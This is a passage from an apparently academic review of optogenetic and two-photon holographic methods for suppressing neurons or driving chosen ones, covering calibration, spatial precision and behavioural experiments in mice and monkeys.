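Muscimol, which acted on a region about 3 millimetres across, produced a larger deficit of 5.5 points. This suggests that cells just outside the lit region helped limit the first effect, though muscimol probably also suppressed each cell more completely. Even removing or cooling much larger parts of the inferior temporal cortex usually lowers performance by only 10% to 15%, so Afraz and colleagues' 2 points should not be compared with a fall to chance performance. *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* calls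 for similar caution. Muscimol changed how monkeys looked at a face but not how they found one in the periphery, and the face neurons that remained active may have been enough for the search.

The face neurons might carry the information that distinguishes male from female faces, or they might detect a face and so allow a later area to make the distinction. The results fit both accounts. Among 16 small regions, suppressing those with more information about face gender produced larger deficits (a correlation of −0.6), but the same regions also tended to be good at detecting faces.

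Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, looked for a selective effect. They used weak light to suppress clusters of cells with the same preferred direction in the motion area MT while two monkeys judged whether dots drifted left or right. On half the trials, the monkey could decline to judge and take a small guaranteed reward, which gave a measure of its confidence.

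Strong suppression biased the monkeys against the cells' preferred direction. When firing near the electrode fell by more than about 45%, the bias equalled the effect of changing the share of dots moving together by 2.1 percentage points. Confidence shifted in the same direction. Fetsch and colleagues describe the brain as subtracting the activity of one pool of MT cells from that of the opposing pool. The bias fits this account, but it doesn't rule out the brain using the ratio of the two pools' activity, because suppressing one pool would bias an animal in the same direction either way.

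The bias then faded. In the ten longest sessions, it was equivalent to 3.5 percentage points during the first 500 trials and 0.7 afterwards, which was indistinguishable from zero, even though the suppression had grown from 28% to 40%. The bias also depended on how long the dots were visible. Early in the sessions, it was 4.7 points when the dots and the light lasted less than about 350 milliseconds, and 0.6 points when they lasted longer.

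The effect of duration is puzzling because short and long trials came in random order, and the light suppressed early activity equally in both. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that downstream areas detect within a few tenths of a second that the suppressed activity is unreliable, and then rely on other sources. Learning from lost rewards is an unlikely explanation, since the monkeys earned about 4% more reward on trials with light. In one monkey, the bias from electrical stimulation had stayed stable throughout the session, so the brain may adapt more readily to some perturbations than to others. Averaging over whole sessions would mostly have shown no reliable effect, and might have suggested that MT hardly matters for judging motion.

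Fetsch and colleagues' recordings also show that a mild average can hide severe suppression. The pooled firing of cells near the electrode fell by only 33% on average, but 20 of the 26 neurons recorded individually were clearly suppressed. Those 20 lost about 101% of their response to the dots, so their firing fell slightly below its resting rate. The experimenters tested the individual neurons under different conditions, using strong motion outside the judgement task. Even so, the "partial" suppression probably removed the visual signal from some cells and left others almost unaffected. Afraz and colleagues found similar variation, with sites losing anything from none to more than all of their evoked spikes.

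### Dose–response experiments in mice

Recent experiments have varied the dose more systematically. In *Context-dependent activation of V1 parvalbumin interneurons enhances visual discrimination*, Kukovska, Wilmes and colleagues (2025) trained ten mice to lick when they saw a grating at one orientation and not to lick at another. They used light to excite parvalbumin cells, a common type of inhibitory neuron, in the primary visual cortex (V1). They measured performance with d′, which is 0 when a mouse responds equally to both gratings and rises as its responses to them become more distinct.

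Silencing V1 abolished the mice's ability to tell the gratings apart, lowering d′ from 3.0 to about −0.25. Weaker suppression throughout the two-second stimulus lowered d′ more gradually, from 2.9 to 0.9 at the strongest dose that did not silence V1. But weak suppression during only the first 120 milliseconds improved performance, raising d′ from 3.1 to as much as 3.45. The mice still licked at the correct grating on at least 95% of trials, but they licked at the wrong one less often, with the rate falling from 20% to as low as 9%.

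The improvement occurred only when the gratings were 90 degrees apart. With gratings 15 degrees apart, no strength or duration of suppression helped. Suppression that began after the first 120 milliseconds impaired performance on both tasks.

Kukovska and colleagues then recorded from V1 in other mice while suppressing its excitatory cells by roughly half. In the easy task, the cells distinguished the gratings better after early suppression and less well during continuous suppression, which matched the changes in behaviour. In the difficult task, changes in how well the cells distinguished the gratings did not match the changes in behaviour. A simulated circuit reproduced the easy-task results only when its excitatory cells competed with one another and responded nonlinearly to their inputs.

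Silencing alone would have shown that mice need V1 for this task. The weaker doses showed that the total number of spikes predicts performance poorly, since removing some early spikes improved it. They also showed that the dose has to be defined by when the light is on as well as by its power. If the light had always stayed on for the whole stimulus, a single curve of performance against light power would not have shown the improvement.

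Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, used graded suppression to test a claim about how the substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr) affects movement. The SNr sends inhibitory signals from the basal ganglia to other brain areas. In the traditional account, it works as a gate that permits a movement when its activity pauses, so one might expect silencing it to make movement easier.

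Ruan and Yin inhibited the SNr with light at 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 milliwatts while mice reached for water. Stronger light made reaching less likely. At the two lowest powers, the mice still reached, but their movements were slower, especially at 2.5 milliwatts. Chemogenetic inhibition also slowed the movements but did not reduce how often the mice succeeded. Exciting the SNr sped up the movements.

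The weaker doses indicate that the amount of SNr activity also affects the speed of a reach, while the strongest dose alone could have suggested that it affects only whether a reach happens. But because SNr cells inhibit one another, light that suppresses some could release others from inhibition. Ruan and Yin used the chemogenetic method, which acts more widely, to address this. Reaching also rebounded when the light went off, more strongly after higher powers, so a graded experiment needs to control how the suppression ends as well as how strong it is. Fetsch and colleagues had reduced a similar burst of firing in MT by dimming their light over 140 milliseconds.

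### Weakening chosen cells

Two-photon inhibition can select cells by what they respond to even when differently tuned cells lie side by side, which ordinary light cannot do, because it uses infrared laser light shaped to fall on individual cell bodies. Forli, Vecchia and colleagues (2018) tested it in the cortex of anaesthetised mice in *Two-Photon Bidirectional Control and Imaging of Neuronal Excitability with High Spatial Resolution*. When lit, their opsin, GtACR2, lets chloride into the cell, which makes the cell less likely to fire.

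Injecting a small current made 14 recorded neurons fire, and shining light on the cell body reduced this firing. The effect declined over about 11 micrometres as the light moved sideways and over about 30 micrometres as it moved up or down. An experimenter can therefore suppress one cell while leaving the firing rates and timing of its neighbours largely unchanged, although neighbours that receive input from it may still be affected.

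In brain slices, more laser power produced a larger inhibitory current, so the method can in principle suppress a cell by degrees. At low power, doubling the light roughly quadrupled the current, so small errors in aim or power could turn mild suppression into severe suppression. Forli and colleagues could check for this in some inhibitory neurons by imaging a fluorescent calcium indicator, which dimmed as the cell's firing fell.

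They did not test behaviour, but selecting cells this way could help answer the question Afraz and colleagues left open. In their recordings, information about face gender and the ability to detect faces were fairly closely correlated across millimetre-sized regions (0.58), but only weakly across individual recording sites (0.25). Suppressing first the cells that best distinguish male from female faces, and then those that best detect faces, could show which of the two the monkeys' judgements depend on.

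## How are chosen neurons driven at their natural rates?

Suppression can only remove spikes that a circuit is already producing. To test whether a particular pattern of activity carries information, an experimenter needs to produce that pattern by making chosen cells fire, each at its own rate. Two-photon holographic stimulation comes close to this. It excites single neurons with the kind of shaped infrared light that Forli and colleagues used to suppress neurons, while a second laser images their activity.

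### The steps of an experiment

Russell, Dalgleish and colleagues (2022), in *All-optical interrogation of neural circuits in behaving mice*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenters make neurons produce an opsin and a fluorescent calcium indicator, which brightens when a cell fires. They inject viruses that carry the genes and wait two to three weeks, or they breed mice that already have the genes.
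2. They replace a piece of skull with a glass window, fix the mouse's head under a microscope, and image the cells while presenting stimuli, such as gratings at several orientations.
3. They work out what each cell responds to. This takes minutes, so they can use the results while the mouse is still in place. In some brain regions, waiting a day would be risky because the cells' tuning drifts.
4. They flash light on candidate cells to find out which ones respond. A cell that visibly contains the opsin may still have too little of it to fire.
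5. They choose the targets and compute a hologram, a pattern that splits the laser into one beam for each target.
6. They deliver pulses of light, often while the mouse performs a task, and use the images to check which cells responded.

The stimulation laser has to hit the cells identified with the imaging laser. To align the two, Russell and colleagues burn a pattern of spots into a fluorescent plastic slide with the stimulation laser and image the holes with the imaging laser. They then compute how to convert one laser's coordinates into the other's, and start again if a spot lands more than about 2 micrometres from its target.

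### Why the light affects so few cells

A single photon of visible light can open an opsin channel, so a visible beam focused on one cell also affects the cells it passes through. In two-photon excitation, the opsin has to absorb two infrared photons at almost the same time, each with about half the energy of a visible photon. The chance of this rises with the square of the light's intensity.

Suppose the beam covers ten times as much area at some depth above the focus as it does at the focus. Its intensity there is a tenth as high, so each opsin molecule absorbs light at a hundredth of the rate. The beam covers ten times as many molecules, so the total effect is a tenth of the effect at the focus. With visible light, the total would be the same at both depths.

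Hira and Isomura (2026), in *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation*, explain that opsins can lose some of this advantage by saturating. An indicator molecule can absorb light again after about 5 nanoseconds, but an opsin channel takes about 10 milliseconds to open and close. A typical imaging laser fires 800,000 pulses in that time. The first pulses open most of the channels at the focus. Later pulses open few more there but keep opening channels in the dimmer light around it. Most stimulation lasers therefore fire fewer, stronger pulses, often one or two million per second instead of 80 million.

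### Splitting and shaping the beam

A spatial light modulator, a reflective chip covered with liquid-crystal pixels, splits the beam. The voltage on each pixel sets how much the pixel delays the light it reflects. The delayed waves pass through the microscope's objective lens and interfere, adding up at some points in the tissue and cancelling at others. With the right delays, the bright points fall on the chosen cells.

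A computer usually finds these delays with the Gerchberg–Saxton algorithm. It starts from a guess, calculates the light pattern that would result, and replaces the brightness in that pattern with that of the desired spots. It then calculates backwards to the chip, corrects the brightness there to match the real laser beam, and repeats the cycle until the spots are good enough. The chip leaves some light undiffracted, which would form an unwanted bright spot, so Russell and colleagues block it with a small piece of reflective material. Fast chips can switch patterns 300 to 600 times per second, according to *Probing neural codes with two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Adesnik and Abdeladim, 2021).

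Each beam then has to open enough opsin channels to make its cell fire. In spiral scanning, moving mirrors sweep a small spot over the cell body. Russell and colleagues typically use a three-turn spiral that lasts 20 milliseconds and delivers 6 milliwatts to each cell. The channels open one after another, so each one has to stay open long enough for their currents to add up. In an early experiment that Hira and Isomura describe, cells fired about 17 milliseconds after a 20-millisecond spiral began. More powerful opsins now allow spirals shorter than a millisecond.

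The alternative is to light the whole cell body at once, which opens the channels together and controls spike timing more tightly. Widening the spot would also stretch it in depth, so that it reached cells above and below. Temporal focusing prevents much of this. A diffraction grating sends the different wavelengths in each laser pulse along slightly different paths that meet again only at the focal plane. Elsewhere the pulse is longer and its peak is weaker, so it causes little two-photon absorption.

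At first, temporal focusing worked only in a single plane. In *Three-dimensional scanless holographic optogenetics with temporal focusing (3D-SHOT)*, Pégard, Mardinly and colleagues (2017) created one temporally focused disc the size of a cell body and used holography to place copies of it in three dimensions.

Lighting the whole cell body takes more power than spiral scanning. Papaioannou and Medini (2022), in *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, cite a comparison in which it took about twice as much in the same preparation, though the gap shrank when the illumination was brief. This power heats the brain, which limits how many cells an experimenter can drive together. *Precise multimodal optical control of neural ensemble activity* reports simultaneous stimulation of up to 50 neurons.

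### Choosing cells without choosing their rates

With these methods, experimenters can choose which cells fire, but for years they stimulated all the chosen cells about equally. Suppose three cells fire at 12, 6 and 2 spikes per second when a mouse sees a vertical grating, and at 2, 6 and 12 when it sees a horizontal one. Each list of rates is a population vector, a point in state space. The same cells respond to both gratings, so only their relative rates distinguish the two.

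Driving all three cells at 10 spikes per second produces a set of rates equally far from both natural sets. If this changes the mouse's behaviour, it shows that the cells can influence behaviour, but not whether the brain uses their relative rates, because the experiment never reproduced either natural set.

Cells given equal light may fire at different rates, because they differ in how much opsin they contain and how easily they fire. Natural rates are also hard to read from images, because the same number of spikes brightens some cells much more than others. Bounds, Sadahiro and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical recreation of naturalistic neural activity with a multifunctional transgenic reporter mouse*, give these two problems as the reason earlier experiments had not controlled the distribution of firing rates across their targets. One earlier method adjusted the light in real time to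 reach a chosen level of fluorescence, but not a chosen number of spikes.

### Calibrating each cell

Bounds and colleagues bred mice whose neurons make the opsin and the indicator as a single protein, so any cell that has one also has the other. The opsin, ChroME, closes quickly, so a cell can recover between pulses and is unlikely to fire twice in response to one pulse.

The first calibration finds the laser power at which each pulse produces about one spike. The experimenters gave each cell five 5-millisecond pulses at a range of powers and measured how much it brightened. As the power rises, more of the pulses produce a spike, until nearly all of them do and the brightness levels off. They fitted each cell's responses with the curve

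F = b / (1 + (a/P)ⁿ)

where F is the fluorescence response, P is the laser power, b is the level at which the response saturates, a is the power that gives half of that level, and n sets the steepness. They defined the target power as the one that gives 80% of b, which works out as a × 4^(1/n). For a cell with a = 25 milliwatts and n = 4, the target power is about 35 milliwatts.

To check that fluorescence could replace an electrode, the researchers used both to estimate the target power for 13 cells in lightly anaesthetised mice. The two estimates differed by an average of 3.4 milliwatts. At the power chosen from fluorescence, each pulse produced an estimated 0.96 spikes.

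In awake mice, the curve fitted 1,057 of 1,730 candidate cells well enough to use. These cells' target powers averaged 35 milliwatts but ranged from 7 to 89. Giving every cell the average power would have delivered five times what the most sensitive cell needed and less than half of what the least sensitive did.

The second calibration relates spikes to fluorescence. Once each pulse produces about one spike, the experimenters can add a known number of spikes and measure the resulting fluorescence. They gave each cell between 1 and 20 pulses in a second and fitted a quadratic curve that passed through zero. The calibration worked for 281 of 350 cells. Recordings from 11 cells showed that they kept up with the pulses, firing 1.17 spikes per pulse at 2 pulses per second and 0.95 at 20 per second.

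### Rebuilding a visual response

Bounds and colleagues then showed the mice gratings drifting in eight directions, for one second each, and recorded how much each calibrated cell in the visual cortex brightened. They used the second curve to estimate how many spikes would produce the same brightness. If a cell had brightened as much during a grating as it had after nine pulses, they gave it nine pulses when they recreated the response to that grating, while a neighbour might receive two.

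To deliver these different numbers within the same second, they divided the second into 50 steps, each with its own hologram aimed at up to ten cells. A computer program assigned cells to each step, spreading each cell's pulses as far apart as possible while keeping the number of cells in each hologram low. The rebuilt patterns included 19 to 43 cells and up to 168 added spikes.

The experimenters compared the rebuilt and visual patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction in state space and 0 when they are at right angles. They tested 40 patterns in three mice.

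| Rebuilt pattern compared with | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The visual response it was meant to copy | 0.70 |
| Shuffled visual responses | 0.46 |
| Responses to other visual stimuli | 0.32 |
| Spontaneous activity | −0.03 |

A score of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the copies were recognisable but far from exact. Some of the shortfall probably comes from noise in the images, which would also keep two showings of the same grating from scoring 1. Responses shuffled across trials, with each cell's identity kept, scored 0.46, which suggests that part of the match came from some cells being more responsive in general rather than from the pattern specific to each grating.

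Cosine similarity also measures only relative rates, so doubling every cell's response would leave the score unchanged. Even the relative rates depend on how fluorescence is converted to spikes. A rapid burst can brighten a cell more than the same number of spaced-out spikes, which would make the experimenters add too many. Bounds and colleagues note that most spikes in these cells do not come in bursts, but that their method could not detect such an error.

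The copies did not reproduce natural spike timing. Because the images were taken about six times per second and the indicator was slow, the recordings gave only an average over the second. Within that second, the program spaced each cell's spikes widely, whereas natural spikes are irregular. The method therefore brings the choice of cells and their relative rates closer to the physiological range, but not their timing or synchrony.

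### How precise is the stimulation?

In brain slices from Bounds and colleagues' mice, spikes followed the light pulses with a jitter of only 0.75 milliseconds, even at 60 pulses per second, so the light itself did not cause the lack of natural timing. An experimenter who knew the natural spike times could therefore try to copy them, although Adesnik and Abdeladim caution that it is unclear how well timing measured in slices carries over to the living brain.

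Spatial precision is a larger problem. Bounds and colleagues moved the light around four cells in brain slices and measured how often each cell fired. The response was at least half its maximum within a region 15 micrometres wide and 28 micrometres deep. A cell body is about 10 micrometres across, so light aimed at one cell can also make a cell directly above or below it fire.

This region grows with laser power because the opsins saturate. Suppose a neighbouring cell receives light half as intense as the target does, and at low power its opsins pass a quarter of the target's current. Without saturation, raising the power fourfold would multiply both currents by 16. But if the target's opsins can pass only four times their original current, the target's current rises only fourfold, while the neighbour's still rises 16-fold and matches it.

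*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off in awake mice with ChRmine, a very sensitive opsin.

| Power per cell (milliwatts) | Share of targets activated | Depth of the affected region (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 35 |
| 1 | 82% | 46 |
| 2 | 98% | 60 |
| 4 | 100% | 66 |
| 8 | 100% | 70 |

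Raising the power above 4 milliwatts did not activate more targets and made the stimulation less precise. The affected region also widened sideways, from 29 micrometres at 2 milliwatts to 38 micrometres at 8 milliwatts. These powers do not apply to other opsins. In the mice that Bounds and colleagues bred, 75 milliwatts per cell produced a clear response in only 70% of targets.

Calibration helps with this trade-off, because giving each cell only the light it needs makes its neighbours less likely to be excited. Bounds and colleagues still used 10% to 20% more than the target power when they rebuilt patterns. Experimenters can also confine the opsin to cell bodies, so that light does not excite other cells through their branches, or put it in fewer cells, so that the cells that have it are further apart.

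Adesnik and Abdeladim point out that stimulation can mislead experimenters when it also activates cells they did not choose. Those cells might cause an effect on behaviour, or they might cancel the effect of the chosen cells and produce a null result. Imaging can reveal some of these unchosen cells, but many lie above or below the imaged planes.

Other cells cannot be driven at all. Only about a third of the excitatory cells in the visual cortex of Bounds and colleagues' mice made the joined protein. Russell and colleagues, who usually add the opsin and the indicator separately, find the opsin in 40% to 50% of the cells that have the indicator. Calibration excludes more candidates, although many of those that Bounds and colleagues excluded may have been too faint to measure or not cells at all. When they identified cells with different software, 81% passed the first calibration, compared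 with 61% before. The rebuilt vector therefore covers only a selected group of cells, and most of the surrounding cortex receives no matching input.

The imaging laser can also disturb the cells, because its light opens opsin channels. In brain slices from Bounds and colleagues' mice, imaging at 45 milliwatts raised the cells' voltage by an average of 1 millivolt. It did not change the firing of four cells in lightly anaesthetised mice. The effect could be slightly greater in awake animals, whose cells are closer to their firing threshold. Experimenters can reduce the effect by using weaker light or spending less time on each cell, but both make the images noisier. They can also pair a red indicator with an opsin that responds to blue light, although Russell and colleagues note that green indicators still give clearer signals.

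### Reaching several areas of cortex

Earlier holographic systems could stimulate only a small patch of cortex, usually less than 1 to 2 square millimetres. Abdeladim and colleagues (August 2026) added holographic stimulation to a mesoscope, a microscope that can image 5 by 5 millimetres of cortex. Their first version could stimulate cells only within a square about 1 millimetre wide, because the size and number of pixels on a spatial light modulator limit how far it can steer light. To reach another visual area, they had to move the microscope.

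Their second version uses fast mirrors to move the modulator's field around the cortex. They divided the accessible region into 81 squares, each 350 micrometres wide, and assigned a mirror position to each. This increased the reachable area roughly tenfold, to 3.2 by 3.2 millimetres, enough to cover several visual areas of a mouse.

The wider reach makes the light less precise. The spot of light is about 34 micrometres deep at the centre and up to 56 at the edge, and cells near the corners need about 1.5 times as much power. The affected region around a cell is often deeper than the spot, and away from the centre it reached 82 micrometres at the highest power tested. Imaging such a large area is also slow, at about three images per second.

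The mirrors take about 19 milliseconds to move the light by 1 millimetre. Abdeladim and colleagues used them to alternate between 35 cells in the primary visual cortex and 35 in a neighbouring visual area called LM. Each group received ten pulses over about a second, with 19 milliseconds between the end of a pulse in one area and the start of the next pulse in the other. Both areas are therefore active during the same second, so an experimenter can study how their effects combine. But the light never reaches both areas at once, so this method cannot show whether the brain uses synchrony between them to within a few milliseconds.

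Abdeladim and colleagues also stimulated groups of cells that preferred the same orientation, to see whether other areas would respond as they do to a real grating. They chose the cells by function but did not tailor their rates, since each target received the same power and the same ten pulses. In principle, the mesoscope could give each cell its own rate using Bounds and colleagues' calibration.

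## What happened when chosen ensembles were activated in behaving animals?

Since 2019, several laboratories have used holographic stimulation to activate an ensemble while a mouse performs a task. An ensemble is a group of neurons chosen because they respond together or share a preference. Stimulating a few tens of cells often changed what the mouse did, and occasionally two cells were enough. It is harder to establish why, because mice can also learn to respond to artificial activity that previously meant nothing to them. Most of these experiments did not set a separate firing rate for each cell.

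### Recalling a task ensemble in visual cortex

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick when they saw one drifting grating (Go) but not when they saw another at right angles to it (No-Go). They scored performance as the percentage of Go trials with a lick minus the percentage of No-Go trials with a lick.

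To find ensembles in the primary visual cortex (V1), the researchers listed which cells were active in each imaging frame of about 200 milliseconds and grouped similar frames. The Go ensemble had about 14 cells and appeared on 88% of Go trials. They then used a statistical model to identify "pattern completion" neurons, which best predicted the ensemble's activity and had the strongest statistical links to other cells. Other laboratories have used a simpler method, choosing 10 to 30 cells by their average responses during the task, according to *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, a 2022 review.

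In six mice, the experimenters activated 6 to 13 cells outside the Go ensemble while the Go grating was visible. They chose this number to make the artificial ensemble about as large as the natural one. Performance fell from 81.5% to 66.8%, mainly because the mice missed more Go trials. Licking also began 0.4 seconds later.

The stimulation also nearly abolished the Go ensemble, which appeared on about 4% of Go trials. The mice may have missed the grating because they lost the Go ensemble or because the added activity interfered with the task in some other way. The deficit is therefore weaker evidence that the ensemble is necessary than a deficit caused by selectively suppressing its cells would be.

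The experimenters then lowered the contrast of the gratings to make the task harder, and activated at least two pattern completion neurons from the Go ensemble. The mice performed better, and the ensemble's activity became more consistent, with the average cosine similarity between its population vectors rising from 0.26 to 0.46. Even with no grating on the screen, activating two of these neurons could make a mouse lick, provided the rest of the ensemble became active too.

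The experimenters chose when to stimulate the two cells, so they could conclude that the stimulation caused the licking. But they did not control when the rest of the ensemble followed. Alertness might make a mouse more likely to lick and also make the rest of the ensemble more likely to follow, so the two events could occur together even if the ensemble did not cause the lick.

The two manipulations also differed in the number of cells activated and the visibility of the gratings. One used 6 to 13 cells and clearly visible gratings, while the other used as few as two cells and faint gratings, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in behaviour came from which cells were activated. The timing was artificial in both. Hira and Isomura report that the light swept over the chosen cells at a regular 20 times per second for two seconds.

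### Two orientations and two cortical layers

Marshel, Kim and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019). They trained seven mice to lick for a grating at one orientation and not for a grating at right angles to it. For each orientation, they chose an ensemble of about 40 V1 cells that preferred it, and a random ensemble of the same size from the surrounding cells. When they stimulated an ensemble without showing a grating, they applied the same rules for reward and punishment as for the grating matched to that ensemble.

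In the first session, one of the seven mice discriminated the two tuned ensembles without any grating (d′ = 2.2 over 22 trials). The other six did so only after several sessions in which the experimenters paired stimulation with faint gratings and slowly raised the contrast from 2% to 5%. During these sessions, stimulating the tuned ensembles improved the mice's discrimination of the gratings.

After this training, all six mice could discriminate the tuned ensembles without gratings. Over the following weeks, five mice that the experimenters kept testing averaged 89% correct with stimulation alone and 91% with gratings alone. Only one of the six mice could discriminate the random ensembles immediately after the paired training, and three of the seven eventually learned to.

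The experimenters also stimulated smaller sets of tuned cells in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex, and in layer 5, a deeper layer with many of the cells that send signals out of the cortex. Performance rose with the number of cells stimulated and levelled off at a few tens. Layer 5 cells were more effective than a similar number of layer 2/3 cells.

In the two most sensitive mice, stimulating two layer 5 cells per ensemble was enough for discrimination. The result comes from only 23 or 24 trials per mouse, and the experimenters chose these mice for their sensitivity, so two cells is closer to the best case than to a typical threshold. They found no significant discrimination when they stimulated single cells.

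### What a random ensemble of the same size controls for

Besides activating cells with a particular preference, stimulation adds spikes to the cortex, warms the tissue and may make the animal sense that something unusual has happened. Stimulating a random ensemble of equal size should have these effects to about the same degree. If this changes behaviour less than stimulating a tuned ensemble does, the difference probably depends on which cells fired.

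This reasoning holds only if the two ensembles respond equally well to the light. Suppose an experimenter targets 40 tuned cells and 40 random ones, but 36 of the tuned cells fire and only 24 of the random ones do. The tuned ensemble could then have a stronger effect just because it adds 50% more spikes. In the trained mice, Marshel and colleagues found that the light activated a larger share of the tuned cells, and they acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference in behaviour. They found no such imbalance in four mice that had not learned the task, but those mice provided no behavioural comparison.

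Tuned and random ensembles differ in more than their preferred stimuli, even when they have equal numbers of active cells. Cells with the same preference often fire together naturally and tend to connect to one another, while a random set may almost never be active together. Driving the tuned set is therefore closer to an on-manifold perturbation, at least for the chosen cells. If driving the random set has no effect, its cells may carry no information about the grating, or the circuit may not pass on a combination that rarely occurs naturally.

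Comparing two natural ensembles with different preferences avoids much of this problem. Each of Marshel and colleagues' tuned ensembles consisted of cells that respond together to a grating, yet the mice licked in response to one and not the other. As with the columns in MT, a general disturbance cannot explain this difference.

Neither comparison identifies the whole code. The cells in a tuned ensemble share a preference, but they may also share targets elsewhere in the brain, and either could explain their influence. We also can't tell from a correct lick whether the mouse saw a grating. With two possible responses, the mouse only has to treat the stimulation as more like one grating than the other, which is also how Marshel and colleagues interpret their result.

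### Can mice simply learn to report stimulation?

A mouse rewarded whenever certain cells fire may learn to detect their firing, whatever those cells normally do. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used such learning to measure how little activity a mouse can notice. In the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, they chose excitatory cells that contained the opsin, regardless of what the cells responded to.

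The experimenters first rewarded mice for licking when ordinary light activated many cells at once. The mice began to anticipate the reward within the first 20 to 100 trials. The experimenters gradually dimmed this light, then switched to holographic stimulation of 200 and later 100 chosen cells. Finally, they mixed trials with 5 to 200 targets and used imaging to count the targets that responded. On average, a little under half did.

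Six mice completed this last test. The more cells responded, the more often the mice licked, along an S-shaped curve:

| Point on the detection curve | Cells activated, average of single-session curves | Cells activated, all sessions pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (defined as the threshold) | 14 | 10 |
| 50% | 22 | 21 |
| 90% (near saturation) | 37 | 45 |

Around the middle of the curve, each extra cell raised the probability of a lick by about 0.05 in single sessions. Each activated cell fired about ten spikes, so the threshold of 14 cells was roughly 140 added spikes. An earlier experiment with ordinary light gave an estimated threshold of about 60 cells and 300 spikes. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that activity in their cells was easier to detect because the cells were closer together and each fired more spikes. In experiments with electrodes, animals could sometimes report strong activation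 of a single neuron, usually one in layer 5 or an inhibitory cell. The 14-cell threshold therefore applies to layer 2/3 excitatory cells in mice with this training and is not a general limit on perception.

The threshold also fell with practice. In 19 mice tested with small groups of cells, the probability of detection rose from 0.17 in one session to 0.28 in the next. The increase was similar whether the experimenters stimulated the same cells in both sessions (14 mice) or different ones (5 mice). The mice had apparently learned to notice a small amount of extra activity in general, not only in particular cells.

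This poses a problem for any experiment that rewards animals for responding to stimulation. Dalgleish and colleagues showed that the brain can use the activity of a few arbitrary cells to guide a lick, but the training may have taught it to do so. The paired training that most of Marshel and colleagues' mice needed could have had the same effect. Even the one mouse that succeeded in its first session had some opportunity to learn, because half of that session's trials combined stimulation with a clearly visible grating.

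Marshel and colleagues tested whether their mice had merely learned what to do when particular cells fired. They moved the imaged region 30 micrometres in depth and chose new tuned ensembles from cells they had never stimulated. Three mice discriminated the new ensembles at once, without more training with faint gratings. A fourth did so even though the experimenters never paired its new ensembles with a grating. Mice did not discriminate new random ensembles, even if they had learned the original random ones.

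Dalgleish and colleagues' mice also transferred their learning to new cells, but a general sensitivity to extra activity could explain this, because they only had to notice that something had happened. Marshel and colleagues' mice had to tell apart two ensembles of similar size, and such a sensitivity would not have told them when to lick. Their transfer between tuned ensembles therefore suggests that they used something related to the cells' orientation preference. It does not show that they would have done so without the paired training, which may have strengthened the link between these cells and licking.

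### Animals that had learned only the natural task

A stronger test uses animals that have never been rewarded for detecting stimulation. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) reported such a test in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track. To receive sugar water, they had to stop in a reward zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. If they licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended and they had to wait at least ten seconds.

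At the start of each session, the experimenters recorded about 600 neurons, roughly a quarter of which were place cells. They then stimulated one group of cells for one second each time the mouse reached the middle of the track. Depending on the session, they stimulated place cells that normally fire in the reward zone, place cells that fire near the start of the track, or cells without a place field.

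| Cells stimulated in the middle of the track | Licking during stimulation | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | Increased | Decreased |
| Start-zone place cells | Did not increase | Increased |
| Cells without a place field | Did not increase | No significant change |

On average, only about 15 reward-zone cells responded to the light. More cells responded in the sessions with non-place cells, so the amount of added activity cannot explain the licking. Across sessions, licking increased more when more reward-zone cells responded, but the increase was unrelated to the total number of stimulated cells.

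The results from start-zone cells help to clarify whether the stimulation affected the mice's sense of where they were. Reward-zone cells are active when a mouse slows down and licks, so they might drive licking without representing a place. But the mice ran past the reward zone more often when the experimenters activated start-zone cells in the middle of the track than when they activated reward-zone cells. We would expect this if the stimulation made the mice behave as though they were further back. Robinson and colleagues interpret the overrunning as a failure to identify the location correctly.

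Reward for detecting the light is unlikely to explain the behavior. Licking in the middle of the track never earned sugar water, and too much of it ended the trial, so the mice had a reason to ignore the stimulation. At first, stimulating reward-zone cells made the mice slow down more often while the light was on, but over later trials they learned to slow down before it came on. After the stimulation ended, they also licked less in the real reward zone, and many place cells had shifted their preferred locations towards the middle of the track. Because stimulation can evidently change the code it is meant to test, the early trials are especially informative.

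The light usually evoked less activity in each place cell than the cell's preferred location did, so the response was probably within the physiological range in strength. The timing was less natural. To reach more cells, the experimenters divided them into five clusters by position in the tissue and stimulated each cluster in turn for 100 milliseconds, so the cells did not necessarily fire in the same order as on the track. The activated cells also represented a different location from the one shown on the screen and represented by the place cells that were already active. Stimulation still shifted behaviour towards what was normal for the chosen location, so at least this effect did not depend on the natural order of firing.

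In *Targeted stimulation of motor cortex neural ensembles drives learned movements*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested mice that had learned a skilled lever press. They stimulated about 20 neurons in layer 2/3 of the primary motor cortex with a brief, synchronous pulse. Stimulating neurons that normally become active before the press begins caused movements that resembled the learned one. Stimulating neurons that normally become active after the press begins did not have this effect.

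Both groups of neurons are active around the press, so comparing them is a stricter test than a comparison with random cells. If the mice had simply felt the stimulation and responded to it by pressing, stimulating either group should have led to lever presses. The result suggests that the early neurons help start the movement, while the later ones may receive feedback from it or control only its later parts.

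A synchronous burst of about 20 neurons is unlikely to copy their natural timing, but the rest of the motor cortex then produced a pattern like the one that accompanies a voluntary press. This may be why such a crude trigger was enough. On some trials, the pattern appeared without any visible movement, so it cannot simply be a consequence of moving, and producing it in these cells does not guarantee the behaviour.

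### The same stimulation in different states

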